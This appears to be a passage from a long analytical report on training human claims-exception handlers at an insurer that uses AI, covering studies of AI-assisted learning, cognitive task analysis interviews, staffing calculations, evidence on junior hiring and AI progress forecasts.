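The seven who asked the assistant only about concepts scored about as well as people without it, and took no longer. The four who repeatedly sent their code back for repair took the longest and learned the least. They attempted the task themselves but had the assistant fix their errors, so they lost the chance to learn from them. Some people typed the assistant's code in by hand instead of pasting it, which took longer and made no notable difference to their scores.

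These groups are tiny (the one that scored 86 per cent had two people), and participants chose how to use the assistant. Those who asked good questions may have been better programmers or more curious. The experiment gives good evidence that the assistant reduced learning on average, but only weak evidence about which habits protect learning.

Shen and Tamkin also had trouble keeping the group without AI from using it. In their first pilot, 35 per cent of that group used AI anyway. In the second, about a quarter did so despite a warning. The problem stopped only when they moved to another recruitment platform and could check screen recordings. An insurer that tells trainees to decide a batch of claims unaided should expect some of them to ask a chatbot.

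### Assistance that left people more able

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), the largest study of AI assistance in a workplace, suggests the opposite. It used data on 5,172 human customer-support agents for a company that sells business software. The company introduced an AI assistant at different times for different agents, which gave the researchers a comparison group. The assistant read the chat between agent and customer and suggested replies, and the agent decided what to send. Agents adopted 38 per cent of the suggestions on average.

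Agents with the assistant resolved 15 per cent more problems an hour. The less skilled and less experienced agents improved by about 30 per cent, while the most skilled worked slightly faster but with slightly lower quality. Agents with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience without it.

These results don't show that agents learned anything, because the assistant was on at the time. To test for learning, the researchers looked at software outages, which lasted from a few minutes to a few hours and left agents to work alone. If agents had only been relying on the assistant, their performance during outages should have fallen back to where it was before they had it. Agents who lost the assistant about a month after getting it were indeed not much quicker than at the start, but those who had used it for three months handled chats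 faster than before, even without suggestions. The improvement was clear among agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the beginning, while those who had mostly ignored them showed none.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues are careful about this result, which has weaknesses. The estimates are noisy because failures were rare, and the failures may have happened when customers had different problems. The only measure available for a single chat was its length, and a short chat can be a bad one. Agents who followed suggestions closely may have been quicker learners anyway.

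This is still the best evidence that novices can keep some of what they learn from a tool that gives them answers, and the details make it believable. The agents ran the whole conversation, even when the assistant supplied some of the sentences, and they saw within seconds how the customer reacted. Before they had the assistant, their on-the-job training consisted of brief weekly sessions in which a manager looked at a few chats and often just pointed to a poor figure, such as a long handling time. The assistant was trained on the company's own conversations, including those of its best agents, and over time the less skilled agents began to write more like the more skilled ones. Some of the top agents' tacit knowledge seems to have reached the novices this way, without the two groups having to sit together.

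Writing experiments give stronger evidence of gains, because the researchers chose at random who got AI. In *Coach not crutch*, Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025) taught online participants five principles of good professional writing, such as using fewer words. The participants then practised by rewriting a poor cover letter. Some had an AI tool that instantly revised the letter according to the principles. Afterwards everyone rewrote a different letter without help.

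In the first of these experiments, with 2,238 people, those who had practised with the tool wrote better letters than those who had practised alone, by 0.38 standard deviations, though they had typed about a quarter as many characters. A day later the advantage was just as large (0.41). Practising alone was no better than not practising. Most of the 150 people asked to guess the result ranked practising alone above practising with AI.

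Lira and colleagues then compared the tool with human experts in an experiment with 2,997 people. Forty-nine professional editors, with an average of 25 years' experience, revised some participants' letters and sent comments. In the later test, people who had practised with AI did slightly better than those who had heard from an editor (0.20 standard deviations) and clearly better than those who had searched the web for examples and tips (0.46). In a further experiment with 2,003 people, some participants practised with the tool and others only looked at a letter that the AI had revised. The two groups improved equally, and both did better than people who practised alone, so the benefit seems to have come from seeing a good example at the right moment.

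Lira and colleagues measured quality with an AI model that scored the letters on the same five principles the tool applied when it revised them. The model's scores agreed well with those of human raters, and other people judged the AI group's letters slightly more likely to win an interview than letters by people who had practised alone. But these judges saw no difference between the AI group and people who had worked with an editor, so the tool's advantage over a good human teacher may only be that its users followed the five principles more closely.

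More recent work suggests that the gains can last at least a week. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. A randomly chosen group could use ChatGPT or similar tools. On a test taken immediately afterwards without AI, that group scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3 per cent. A week later the group still led by 5.1 points, and the essays it wrote without AI were better written and more relevant.

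Contractor and Reyes read the students' ChatGPT conversations and found the same split as among the programmers. About half of the AI users worked with the assistant, mostly by asking it to explain things, and they kept their gains a week later. About a third had it do the work for them. These students' first essays were better than those of students without AI, but the improvement had gone by the second session. Here too, the students chose their own approach. Each test also had only five multiple-choice questions, which measured knowledge of a topic but were a poor measure of judgement.

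Smaller studies of AI as a coach are mostly favourable. Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, gave 274 people maths problems with hints by ChatGPT, hints by human tutors, or no hints. Only those with ChatGPT's hints learned significantly more than people without hints, although the two kinds of hint did not differ significantly. *AI-Powered Personal Tutors as a Scalable Solution to the 2-Sigma Problem* describes AI tutors for pharmacy students in Houston that drew only on material their teachers had checked. Grades rose after the tutors were introduced, but the study compared students from different years, and many other things may have changed. In some courses, every student who answered the survey agreed that the tutor had improved their understanding, but the Turkish experiment gives some reason to doubt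 such self-reports.

### Why the results differ

One explanation is that people learn when they attempt the task themselves and don't when AI attempts it for them. Much of the evidence fits. GPT Tutor made students work out the answer and did no harm. Programmers and undergraduates who asked for explanations did better than those who asked for finished work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite an experiment by Kumar and colleagues in which students learned more from AI explanations of maths problems if they had tried the problems first.

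But this cannot explain why people in Lira's experiment learned to write better letters by looking at an example, or why the support agents who copied the most suggestions improved more than those who didn't follow them.

Lira and colleagues offer part of the answer, which is that a finished cover letter shows how to write one. A reader who has heard that shorter is better can see which sentences were cut. The answer to a maths problem doesn't show the steps that led to it, and working code doesn't show what its author had to understand. A good reply to an annoyed customer is more like the letter, in that it shows how to write such a reply.

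The rest probably depends on how much correction people got without AI. Programmers without the assistant got an error message every time they misunderstood Trio, and the assistant removed that feedback. People who practised cover letters alone got a single suggestion at the end, and nothing else showed them when a letter was dull. The support agents had their weekly session with a manager. AI hurt novices where it replaced a good source of correction, and it helped where they had hardly any. If that is right, the insurer should look most closely at the parts of the job where its juniors now get quick and reliable corrections.

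Most of the gains are also on ordinary cases. Lira's participants practised on one cover letter and took the test on another. Half of the support agents' chats were about payroll and taxes or access to accounts, and their chats during software failures were presumably much the same. Nobody in these experiments had to decide a different kind of case from the ones they had practised on. The debugging questions came closest to this, and they showed the largest loss.

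Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured the assistant's effect on less common problems, but only while it was running. It shortened chats on the most common topics by about 10 per cent, on moderately rare ones by 14 per cent and on the rarest by 11 per cent. According to the abstract of the published version of *Generative AI at Work* (2025), agents had little experience with moderately rare problems, but the system still had enough data on them. Exception handlers often work on cases where the system has no good answer either.

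Work done with AI is also weak evidence of who would make a good handler. In the Turkish school, both assistants narrowed the gap between weak and strong students during practice, but it returned in the exam. Contractor and Reyes found that stronger students tended to learn more from AI. If the insurer promotes the juniors whose AI-assisted output looks best, it may be choosing almost at random.

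In the insurer's training, the order of steps probably matters most. Trainees deciding whether and how much to pay should commit to a decision before the assistant shows them anything, because a figure alone does not show how anyone reached it. When they are learning to write to customers, they could see a good letter early. The assistant will also need guidance to coach well. GPT Tutor's instructions included the right answer and the usual mistakes, and without that information the same model was wrong about half the time. The insurer cannot rely on an AI system to correct a trainee's decision on a claim that the system could not settle itself, although it might usefully play an angry customer. It can coach on old claims if the insurer knows how they turned out and an experienced handler has written down where people go wrong.

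### Months at the longest

Most of these studies lasted hours or weeks, and expertise takes years. Shen and Tamkin tested their programmers within about an hour. Lira and colleagues waited a day, and Contractor and Reyes a week. The Turkish students had four sessions in a term, with an exam at the end of each. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed people for months, but could measure their unaided work only by the length of their chats. One of the longer trials that Contractor and Reyes list is a 12-week chess course. Radiologists kept improving for about three years after qualifying.

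*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a review pooling many studies, found no significant difference between short and long uses of AI. This is mildly encouraging because it suggests that early gains may last. But the studies cover university learning, and failing to find a difference is weak evidence that there isn't one.

The short-term results could overstate or understate the long-term effects. A programmer who didn't understand Trio in the first hour may learn it in the second week, when something breaks and the assistant can't fix it. Small losses may also build up, because each idea a novice hasn't understood makes the next one harder to learn. Gains from good examples might stop once the novice has seen enough of them. Shen and Tamkin call for studies that follow novices inside real companies.

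The tools have also changed since the main experiments, which used chat assistants built on models from 2024 or earlier. Novices using those assistants at least had to type a question and read the reply. Shen and Tamkin expect AI agents to harm learning more because agents require even less of the person. With agents, many novices would go from a tool that answers questions to one that does the work, and the nearest evidence on that is still Beane's research on residents. An insurer could introduce agents one team at a time and test every junior each quarter on work done without AI. After two or three years, it would have better evidence about its own trainees than any of these experiments can provide.

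## Finding out what an exception handler must be able to do

Before the insurer can choose old claims for its newcomers or tell an assistant what to coach, it has to find out what its sixteen handlers do with the 20,000 claims that reach them. A job description won't help much, so the insurer should question the handlers before they retire.

### Why a claim reaches a person

A sensible start is to sort last year's exceptions by the reason a person had to decide them. The invented insurer has seven such reasons.

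| Reason | Example | Skill it calls for | Claims a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | The customer cleared out a flooded cellar and took no photographs | Working out which fact would settle the claim and who might have it | 7,000 |
| High stakes | A £300,000 house fire with an obvious cause | Estimating a large loss, and how far out the estimate could be | 5,000 |
| A customer who insists | A man has heard the reasons for a refusal twice and wants to speak to a person | Noticing whether he has offered a new fact, and changing the decision only if he has | 3,000 |
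| Conflicting rules | The policy covers storm damage but excludes damp, and the wall has both | Knowing what each rule is for and which should give way | 2,000 |
| Legal duty | The law requires a person to review a certain kind of refusal | Reaching an independent view and giving reasons that an outsider can check | 1,500 |
| Suspected AI error | The system's figure is ten times the cost of similar claims | Working out the claim afresh and finding where the system went wrong | 1,000 |
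| Novelty | A new type of home battery caused the damage | Reasoning from how the thing works, and finding the nearest useful precedent | 500 |

A handler who lacks a fact should go and get it, but looking for more information doesn't help when two rules conflict, because another document won't settle which should give way. Ashraf (2026) writes in *Performance Analysis Technique* that written procedures in oil, gas and chemical plants are sometimes out of date, and that following them rigidly can stop workers finishing a task. With a novel claim, there may be no rule to follow. The £300,000 fire claim may be easy to understand, and reaches a person only because a small percentage error costs a lot. Someone who reviews refusals because the law requires it mainly has to avoid agreeing with the system out of habit.

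The sorting needs some care because the system may record a missing photograph when the real difficulty is that the customer's story makes no sense, and many claims reach a person for two reasons at once. Two handlers could label the same few hundred claims separately and then discuss where their labels differ.

If the claims are shared evenly, each handler gets about 440 a year with missing information, but only 31 novel ones and about 60 suspected errors. Frequency alone should not decide which types to study closely. *A Procedural Guide to Cognitive Task Analysis* (Hall, Gott and Pokorny, 1995) describes how US Air Force researchers chose which aircraft maintenance tasks to analyse. They looked at how often technicians did each task and how long it took to learn, then picked out the complex ones, judging complexity by how unpredictable the conditions were and how many decisions the task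 required. By those criteria, the insurer would closely study novel claims and conflicting rules, and could probably cover most legal reviews in a short lesson.

### Questioning experts about hard cases

If the insurer asked its handlers to write down how they decide, they would leave a lot out. *Critical design choices in healthcare simulation education* reports that clinical experts who teach recall only about 30 per cent of the decisions and strategies that have become automatic for them, and may fill the gaps with wrong assumptions. Logan's theory suggests this happens because a person who answers from memory no longer works through the rule, and so has no steps to report.

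Cognitive task analysis is a family of methods, mostly structured interviews, for recovering this reasoning. The interviewer asks about particular cases rather than the job in general. *Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis* (Hoffman, 2005) describes a weather forecaster who predicted when fog would lift by looking towards the city centre and counting the floors she could see on the buildings. If the tenth floor was still hidden at ten in the morning, she reckoned that pilots could not take off until after lunch. Such a rule is valuable but unlikely to be written into an official procedure.

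The Air Force researchers named their method PARI after the four things an interviewer records at each step of a diagnosis: the precursor (the reason for acting), the action, the result and the interpretation. In one example from Hall and colleagues, a unit taken off an aircraft has failed a test. To check whether a resistor in the unit is good, the technician removes a cable and measures the resistance. The reading is 1.55 megohms, and the technician concludes that the fault is in the test station or the equipment connecting it to the unit, not in the unit itself.

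Before the interviews, the researchers choose their experts, preferably people who have recently trained novices, and agree with them on which complex tasks to study. Each expert then lists every type of fault they can think of. Pairs of experts merge their lists and group faults that take similar knowledge and skill to solve. For each group, an expert designs a problem that has no quick fix and writes down the symptoms a technician would see at the start. The designer also solves the problem, to prepare for the moves other people might make, and keeps the cause secret.

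A second expert then solves the problem aloud, while the designer supplies the result of each action. The second expert is not told the cause, because experts who already know it consider a much narrower range of possibilities. At each step the interviewer asks why the solver took that action and how they interpret the result, and has them sketch the relevant equipment. The interviewer and solver then go through the solution again. This time the interviewer asks what other results the solver might have got and what else they could have tried, and has them rate each alternative on a seven-point scale. Less skilled technicians attempt the same problems, and a separate group of experts checks that the problems cover the job.

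Claims handlers could do this with old files. Suppose a handler remembers a £6,400 claim for a kitchen ruined by a burst pipe, which the system passed on because the plumber's invoice was dated two days before the burst. A second handler, who has never seen the file, reads the claim as it first arrived, and the interviewer asks what she would do first. She says she would ring the plumber. Asked why, she says that either he got the date wrong or he had been out to the pipe before, and that the customer might not mention an earlier visit. The first handler, answering for the plumber, says he had come to look at a dripping joint. The interviewer asks the second handler what that tells her, and she says the pipe was leaking before it burst. She no longer suspects an invented claim, and now wants to know whether the policy excludes slow leaks. When they go back over this step, the interviewer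 asks what else she could have done. She says she could have written to the customer, but that a letter about dates sounds like an accusation.

The insurer's manual probably tells handlers to query inconsistent dates. A trainer also learns from the interview whom to ask, why, and what each possible answer would mean.

Hall and colleagues found that experts and novices knew much the same procedures. Novices could often carry out a measurement but did not know when to use it, whereas experts usually had a particular suspicion to test. The experts also considered how likely each fault was and how hard it would be to check. One expert thought a pushed-in pin was more likely than a bad resistor, and left the test station until later because it was harder to investigate. A newcomer at the insurer will likewise soon learn how to order an assessor's report but take much longer to learn when one is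 worth ordering.

### Reconstructing a real decision

PARI depends on problems that experts make up, while Klein's critical decision method starts from a real incident. The method grew out of his research on fire commanders, and Gary Klein's *Critical Decision Method* dates it to 1988. Brown, Power and Gore (2024), in *Cognitive Task Analysis*, describe this kind of interview as four passes over the same incident.

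In the first pass, the expert picks a difficult incident in which they made the decisions and their actions affected the outcome. They tell the story with as little interruption as possible. In the second, the interviewer retells it from notes. The expert corrects any mistakes, and together they draw up a timeline of the turning points. In one study, the interviewer helped emergency commanders by asking them to choose the key scenes for a Hollywood film of the incident.

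In the third pass, the interviewer goes through those turning points slowly, asking what information the expert used, how they knew they could trust it, what else they considered and why they rejected it, and whether the case reminded them of an earlier one. In the fourth pass, the interviewer asks what might have happened. Researchers who interviewed hospital consultants about difficult referrals to intensive care asked how a novice might have acted, what the consultants would do differently with hindsight, and what advice they would give. The consultants often recalled mistakes that less experienced doctors had made. Answers like these would give the insurer the list of common errors that an AI assistant needs to coach trainees well.

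The insurer could use the critical decision method for rare or complicated claims that would be hard to invent, and PARI to compare several people on the same problem. It also has an advantage over the fire service, because a handler can check their memory against the claim file.

Interviews need a separate question about suspected AI errors. Hoffman's list of interview questions includes one about times when the expert's judgement conflicted with the data or the equipment. Brown and colleagues explain that experts know equipment can mislead, while novices may trust it. Handlers who have caught an AI error can describe what revealed it, and these accounts would be worth collecting as the cases occur.

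### What experts still leave out

Better questions reduce the omissions but do not remove them. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that people forget and may later make up a stronger reason for a decision. They reply that the aim is to learn how someone approached a decision, not exactly what happened or which choice was correct. That is a fair answer for a researcher, but a trainer may end up teaching newcomers the made-up reason.

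The usual remedy is to question several experts. Brown and colleagues give three to five as the minimum. Hall and colleagues usually used six to eight, because no single expert shows the full range of strategies. *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools* describes interviews with typically more than 15 surgeons. As a rough illustration, if each expert mentioned a random 30 per cent of the decisions that matter, five experts would together mention 83 per cent (1 − 0.7⁵), and eight would mention 94 per cent. The real figures are probably lower, because the decisions that one expert makes without thinking are likely to be automatic for the others too. Watching handlers at work therefore also helps, as does having a newcomer try to decide an old claim using only what the experts said. The points where the newcomer gets stuck show what is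 missing.

Good experts are also scarce. Among 25 to 30 technicians, Hall and colleagues generally found only one or two who met their standard. These experts averaged eight to ten years' experience and still did the work themselves. At that rate, the insurer could expect to find about one among its sixteen handlers. It may have to bring back retired colleagues or ask another insurer for help, as the Air Force researchers sometimes had to visit a second or third site. The insurer should choose experts by how their decisions turned out, because confidence is a poor guide to skill.

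The effort seems worthwhile. Brown and colleagues cite a review of 20 studies of training designed with cognitive task analysis, which found an average benefit of 0.87 standard deviations, a large effect. An insurer with one or two good experts might gain more or less than that. The method is still in use, and Militello (2026) describes applying it to training people to recognise sepsis and to designing teams that combine people with autonomous systems.

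### Auditing the apprenticeship tasks

Once the insurer knows which skills handlers need, it can ask where they learned them. Interviews about dramatic claims may miss this, because handlers probably learned a good deal from uneventful ones. In *Exploring everyday work as a dynamic non-event and adaptations to manage safety*, anaesthesia staff discussed complex but everyday scenarios instead of recalling a critical incident. The insurer could give each handler a bundle of ordinary claims from the year they joined and ask what they learned to look for from each kind.

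The table below shows the sort of result this might produce, using invented entries. Each column is a skill identified by sorting the exceptions, and each entry shows how much an ordinary task taught that skill. A real insurer would fill in the entries from its interviews.

| Ordinary task, and who does it now | Missing facts | Conflicting rules | Novel claims | Large losses | Written reasons | Insistent customers | System errors |
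|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chasing documents (AI) | much | – | – | – | – | some | – |
| Checking cover (AI) | – | much | some | – | some | – | – |
| Pricing small repairs and checking invoices (AI) | some | – | some | some | – | – | – |
| Drafting refusal letters (AI) | – | some | – | – | much | some | – |
| Copying figures between forms (AI) | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Answering customers' calls (people) | some | – | – | – | – | much | – |
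| **Still taught by ordinary work** | some | none | none | none | none | much | none |

Once AI does the work in the first five rows, people no longer learn from ordinary work how to deal with conflicting rules, novel claims or large losses, or how to write reasons. Juniors never learned to find the system's errors this way, because there was no system to check.

Handling exceptions may itself teach skills that ordinary work no longer does. A newcomer with a full share of exceptions would decide about 310 high-stakes claims a year and 125 with conflicting rules. If a senior colleague reviewed enough of those decisions, the newcomer might need little other practice with either kind. Novel claims and system errors are harder to learn this way because they are rare and it may take months to find out whether the handler was right. The insurer should therefore plan separate training for these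 two first.

### Copying the old syllabus

The cheapest plan for the insurer would be to keep its existing training course for juniors and cut whatever AI now does. But that course is likely to be mostly about procedures, which are easy to write down and test. Gott (1995), in *Cognitive Technology Extends the Work Environment and Accelerates Learning in Complex Jobs*, notes that training in troubleshooting had typically taught the observable procedures and little else, and that courses in formal theory had repeatedly failed when trainees had no chance to apply it. At the insurer, the learning marked "much" in the table mostly happened at the desk, so it was never in the course. If the insurer kept the course and dropped the ordinary claims, it would lose the more useful part of the training. The course would also contain nothing on how to find the system's errors.

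Using the AI system's own rules as the syllabus would be a mistake for a different reason. Hall and colleagues describe an attempt to teach students the rules in MYCIN, an early medical expert system. MYCIN could perform well without knowledge of how the human body works, but the students could not learn or retain the rules because they lacked that knowledge.

### Training only for today's exceptions

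A course built entirely from this year's exceptions would train handlers for the weaknesses of one version of one system. If the current model can't read handwritten invoices, handlers will see thousands of them, and a course based on those claims will make people very good at reading handwriting. The next model may read the invoices without trouble but make mistakes on claims for shared driveways that the current model handles well.

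Hall and colleagues distinguish routinised expertise, which is efficiency at set procedures in stable, recognisable situations, from adaptive expertise. People with adaptive expertise know why a procedure works, so they can change it or devise a new one when the situation changes. An exception handler needs the adaptive kind. The Air Force experts had to describe faults in general terms, such as a signal misrouted by a stuck relay, rather than a stuck relay on a particular circuit card. The insurer could likewise build lessons around documents that the system can't interpret, and use handwritten invoices as this year's example.

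The surgical framework includes asking experts how the skills an operation requires might change. A claims handler could answer a similar question about the next model, though probably not very accurately. The framework also allows three to six months for the whole analysis, so if an insurer changes its model twice a year, the results could be out of date almost as soon as they are ready. A better plan is to do the full analysis once and repeat only the sorting whenever the model changes. Before the new model goes live, the insurer can run it on last year's claims and list those it newly settles and those it newly passes to people. When the first unfamiliar exceptions arrive, Hoffman's shortened critical decision interview, which asks about the person's most recent problem, would be enough to find out how handlers dealt with them. The course should also keep some exceptions that the system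 now settles, because a later model may fail on them again.

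## How many handlers to train, and whether they will be needed

The number of people the insurer should train depends first on how many of its handlers leave. Suppose two of its sixteen handlers retire, resign or change jobs each year. Training takes four years, and only half of those who start it finish, because the rest find other work or turn out to be bad at the job. The insurer must therefore start training four people each year to replace the two who leave.

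The insurer has four cohorts of trainees. Each starts with four people and shrinks to two as some drop out, averaging three, so the insurer has about 12 trainees in post, compared with 16 if everyone stayed. That is three trainees for every four handlers, which may surprise a manager used to juniors who covered their own salaries by settling ordinary claims.

The same sums in general form are:

- handlers needed = claims × (1 − settlement rate) × hours per exception ÷ case-hours per handler
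- entrants a year = handlers needed × share who leave each year ÷ share of entrants who finish
- trainees in post = entrants a year × years of training × (1 + share who finish) ÷ 2

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Handlers needed | Leave each year | Start each year | Trainees in post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (95% settled, one in eight leaves, four years, half finish) | 16 | 2 | 4 | 12 |
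| One handler in four leaves each year | 16 | 4 | 8 | 24 |
| Training takes two years | 16 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Four entrants in five finish | 16 | 2 | 2.5 | 9 |
| AI settles 97.5% of claims | 8 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| AI settles 90% of claims | 32 | 4 | 8 | 24 |

People handle only the claims the system doesn't settle, so a rise of just two and a half percentage points in the settlement rate halves the number of handlers and trainees needed. Someone who starts a four-year course in January 2027 qualifies at the end of 2030, so the insurer has to guess now what its system will be able to settle in 2031. Halving the length of training would make forecasting easier and halve the number of trainees at any one time, though the yearly intake would stay the same.

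With so few people, averages can also mislead. If each of sixteen handlers has a one-in-eight chance of leaving in a given year, nobody leaves in about one year in eight, and four or more leave about as often. The insurer would need one or two extra handlers.

The table also assumes that the course has been running for years, but the insurer has no trainees yet. If it starts the course in January 2027 and hires nobody from outside, it will lose six or seven handlers before the first trainees qualify, leaving about nine (16 × 0.875⁴ ≈ 9.4). To have sixteen handlers again by the end of 2030, it would need to take on about thirteen trainees in the first year, which is probably more than its remaining handlers could teach.

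### Whether employers are taking on fewer juniors

Other employers face the same choice, and many seem to be hiring fewer young people for work that AI can do. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used ADP payroll records covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time American employees a month. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do and divided them into fifths. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

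Two earlier figures from the same project are still in circulation, 13 per cent from the first version in August 2025 and 16 per cent from a later one. Both came from a statistical model that allowed for changes at each firm. The August 2026 revision uses the simpler comparison, which gives a gap of 15 per cent in the July 2025 data. The gap has therefore widened by four points in about a year, not the six implied by comparing the revision with the first version. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which updates the figures monthly, showed in October 2026 that the declines for young workers were still deepening. Young customer service representatives were among those affected.

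Young workers' employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell mostly because employers hired fewer of them. Separation rates, which cover both resignations and dismissals, fell at least as much for these workers as for young workers in the least exposed occupations. Employment also fell mainly where people use AI to do tasks for them, and was flat or rising where they use it as a collaborator.

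Britain looks similar. King's College London's *New study reveals early impact of AI on job market in UK* (2025) describes an analysis of millions of job advertisements and LinkedIn profiles by the economist Bouke Klein Teeselink. Firms whose staff did the work most exposed to AI cut employment by 4.5 per cent on average, and junior positions by 5.8 per cent. They also became 16.3 percentage points less likely to advertise any vacancy. The losses were concentrated in high-paying firms.

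Klein Teeselink doubts that these firms had already replaced people. *Bouke Klein Teeselink on AI, Automation, & the Future of Work* (Singh, 2026), an interview, quotes him suggesting that firms may have cut hiring because they do not know whether they will need people in a few years. A firm can then lose its juniors because of a forecast, before AI has taken over any of their work.

#### Remote work and other explanations

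Working from home may explain much of the decline in junior hiring. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) studied 243 million new hires and 407 million online job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. The occupations most exposed to AI are largely the ones people can do from home, and the two rankings have a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean an identical order. Taken separately, each kind of exposure predicts that juniors' share of new hires fell by about five percentage points more by 2025 in occupations two standard deviations more exposed. When they put both in the same model, the effect of home working remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. The timing also fits, because the relative decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, according to Forked Lightning's *Remote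 work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, and ChatGPT was not released until that November.

In Lambert and Schindler's explanation, firms hire juniors partly as an investment in future seniors. Remote juniors take more effort to supervise and learn more slowly, so the investment is worth less. This fits the finding that young software engineers got more feedback when they sat near experienced colleagues. If they are right, the insurer could fix part of the problem by seating juniors near experienced handlers.

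When Brynjolfsson and his co-authors added Lambert and Schindler's measure of home working to their model of American payroll data, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths narrowed only from 17.9 to 15.2 points. Allowing for the share of graduates in each occupation made more difference, cutting the gap to 9.1 points. Allowing for education, home working and interest rates together left a gap of 8.0 points, which could be due to chance. The study cannot show whether graduates are doing badly for reasons unrelated to AI or because AI does what college teaches. Some of the divergence also began before ChatGPT. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) add in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a note published with the revision, that the gap is larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys. They call their results descriptive rather than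 causal.

*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found that unemployment among Americans aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree did not spike in June, July and August 2026, when new graduates look for work, compared with earlier summers. It also did not rise significantly compared with unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but were not looking for one added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but there was still no significant rise in 2026. This does not contradict the payroll study, because a graduate who works in a shop instead of a claims department is still employed, though not learning about claims.

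Results from elsewhere also conflict. Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026) reports that the ifo Institute in Germany found a 14 per cent fall since 2022 in full-time employment of 20- to 24-year-olds in occupations highly exposed to AI, from about 279,000 to 239,000. It also reports that Eurofound, an EU agency, found no disproportionate effect on the young across the 27 member states up to 2025. In Canada, hiring rates for people under 30 fell more in jobs with low exposure to AI (from 4 to 3.3 per cent) than in jobs that AI might replace (from 3.2 to 3 per cent), according to HeadTopics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*.

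In France, vacancies in occupations exposed to AI fell by similar amounts for jobs requiring less than one year's experience and for those requiring more than four, according to IT-Online's *AI and employment* (2026). If employers are cutting at every level, they may expect to need fewer people, including experts.

Employers are probably taking on fewer junior office workers than before, and AI is probably one of several reasons. It is unclear how much of the decline is due to AI, and AI's share may differ by country.

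None of these studies measures expertise. A payroll record shows that someone has a job, but not whether they decide claims or paste figures into a form. An employer that halves its intake and teaches the remaining juniors well could end up with more good handlers than one that keeps hiring and lets AI do their thinking. Effects on the supply of experts would also be delayed. People whom firms did not hire in 2023 would have finished a four-year apprenticeship in 2027, so steady employment among experienced workers today is weak evidence about the next decade.

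### If AI learns to settle the exceptions

The staffing calculations assume that people will still be needed to handle exceptions in 2031. If AI systems learn to settle most exceptions before the first trainee qualifies, the insurer will have spent four years training people for a job that has largely disappeared.

Recent progress makes this a serious possibility. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task a system can complete with a 50 per cent success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts that length at three and a half minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. By spring 2026 METR's estimate was at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, and METR warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure anything longer. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*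 (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) estimates that the length of task systems complete with an 80 per cent success rate doubles about every four months. At that pace it would double twelve times while one trainee qualified, a roughly 4,000-fold increase. Few people would extrapolate that far with confidence, but it is equally bold to plan training on the assumption that today's system will still be in use in 2031.

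Much less progress than that would make the insurer's training unnecessary. If it trains and hires nobody, departures will leave it with about nine handlers at the end of 2030, enough for about 11,700 exceptions a year. With the same 400,000 claims, those handlers could deal with all the exceptions if the system settled 97.1 per cent of claims. The insurer could therefore do without the people it trained in 2027 if the system gained two percentage points in four years.

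The length of the tasks an AI system can complete is a poor guide to whether it will be able to handle exceptions. An exception takes a handler about an hour, and the best systems passed that length on METR's tests in 2025. But those tests are mostly software tasks that come with the necessary information and have a result METR can check. The insurer's system passes a claim to a handler because the customer took no photographs, or because two clauses conflict, and being able to do longer tasks does not help with either. Reliability matters more. A system that got 80 per cent of the exceptions right would get 4,000 a year wrong. Handlers make mistakes too, so the fair test is to give both the same old claims and compare their errors. The acceptable error rate may be much lower for house fires than for cracked phones.

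Expert forecasts of general AI progress vary too widely to settle whether handlers will be needed. A trainee who qualifies at the end of 2030 can expect to work as a handler for about eight years, until the end of 2038, if one in eight handlers leaves each year. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a roughly 60 per cent chance that an AI system would build its own successor without people by the end of 2028, before the trainee qualifies, as The Decoder reported in May 2026. In July 2026, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected the first general AI system in October 2032, less than two years into the trainee's career. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reported medians of 2050 among its experts and 2047 among its superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction. Both dates are long after the trainee would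 have left, but they are for a more demanding milestone, AI that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, and assume that this happens before 2100. The institute also thinks its median expert has been substantially underestimating progress.

The insurer can estimate how many handlers it will need by running each new model on last year's claims and counting the exceptions that no longer need a person. It will learn more this way than by predicting when general AI will arrive, because settling claims doesn't require general AI, and its arrival would not by itself make customers accept the decisions.

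### What could keep people in the work

#### Exceptions that need a person

Better AI would remove only some of the insurer's 20,000 exceptions. A more capable system could well settle many of the 10,500 claims with missing information, conflicting rules, suspected AI errors or novel features. The other 9,500 reach a person because the law requires a human decision, or the company or customer wants one, and these would keep seven or eight handlers busy (9,500 ÷ 1,250 = 7.6).

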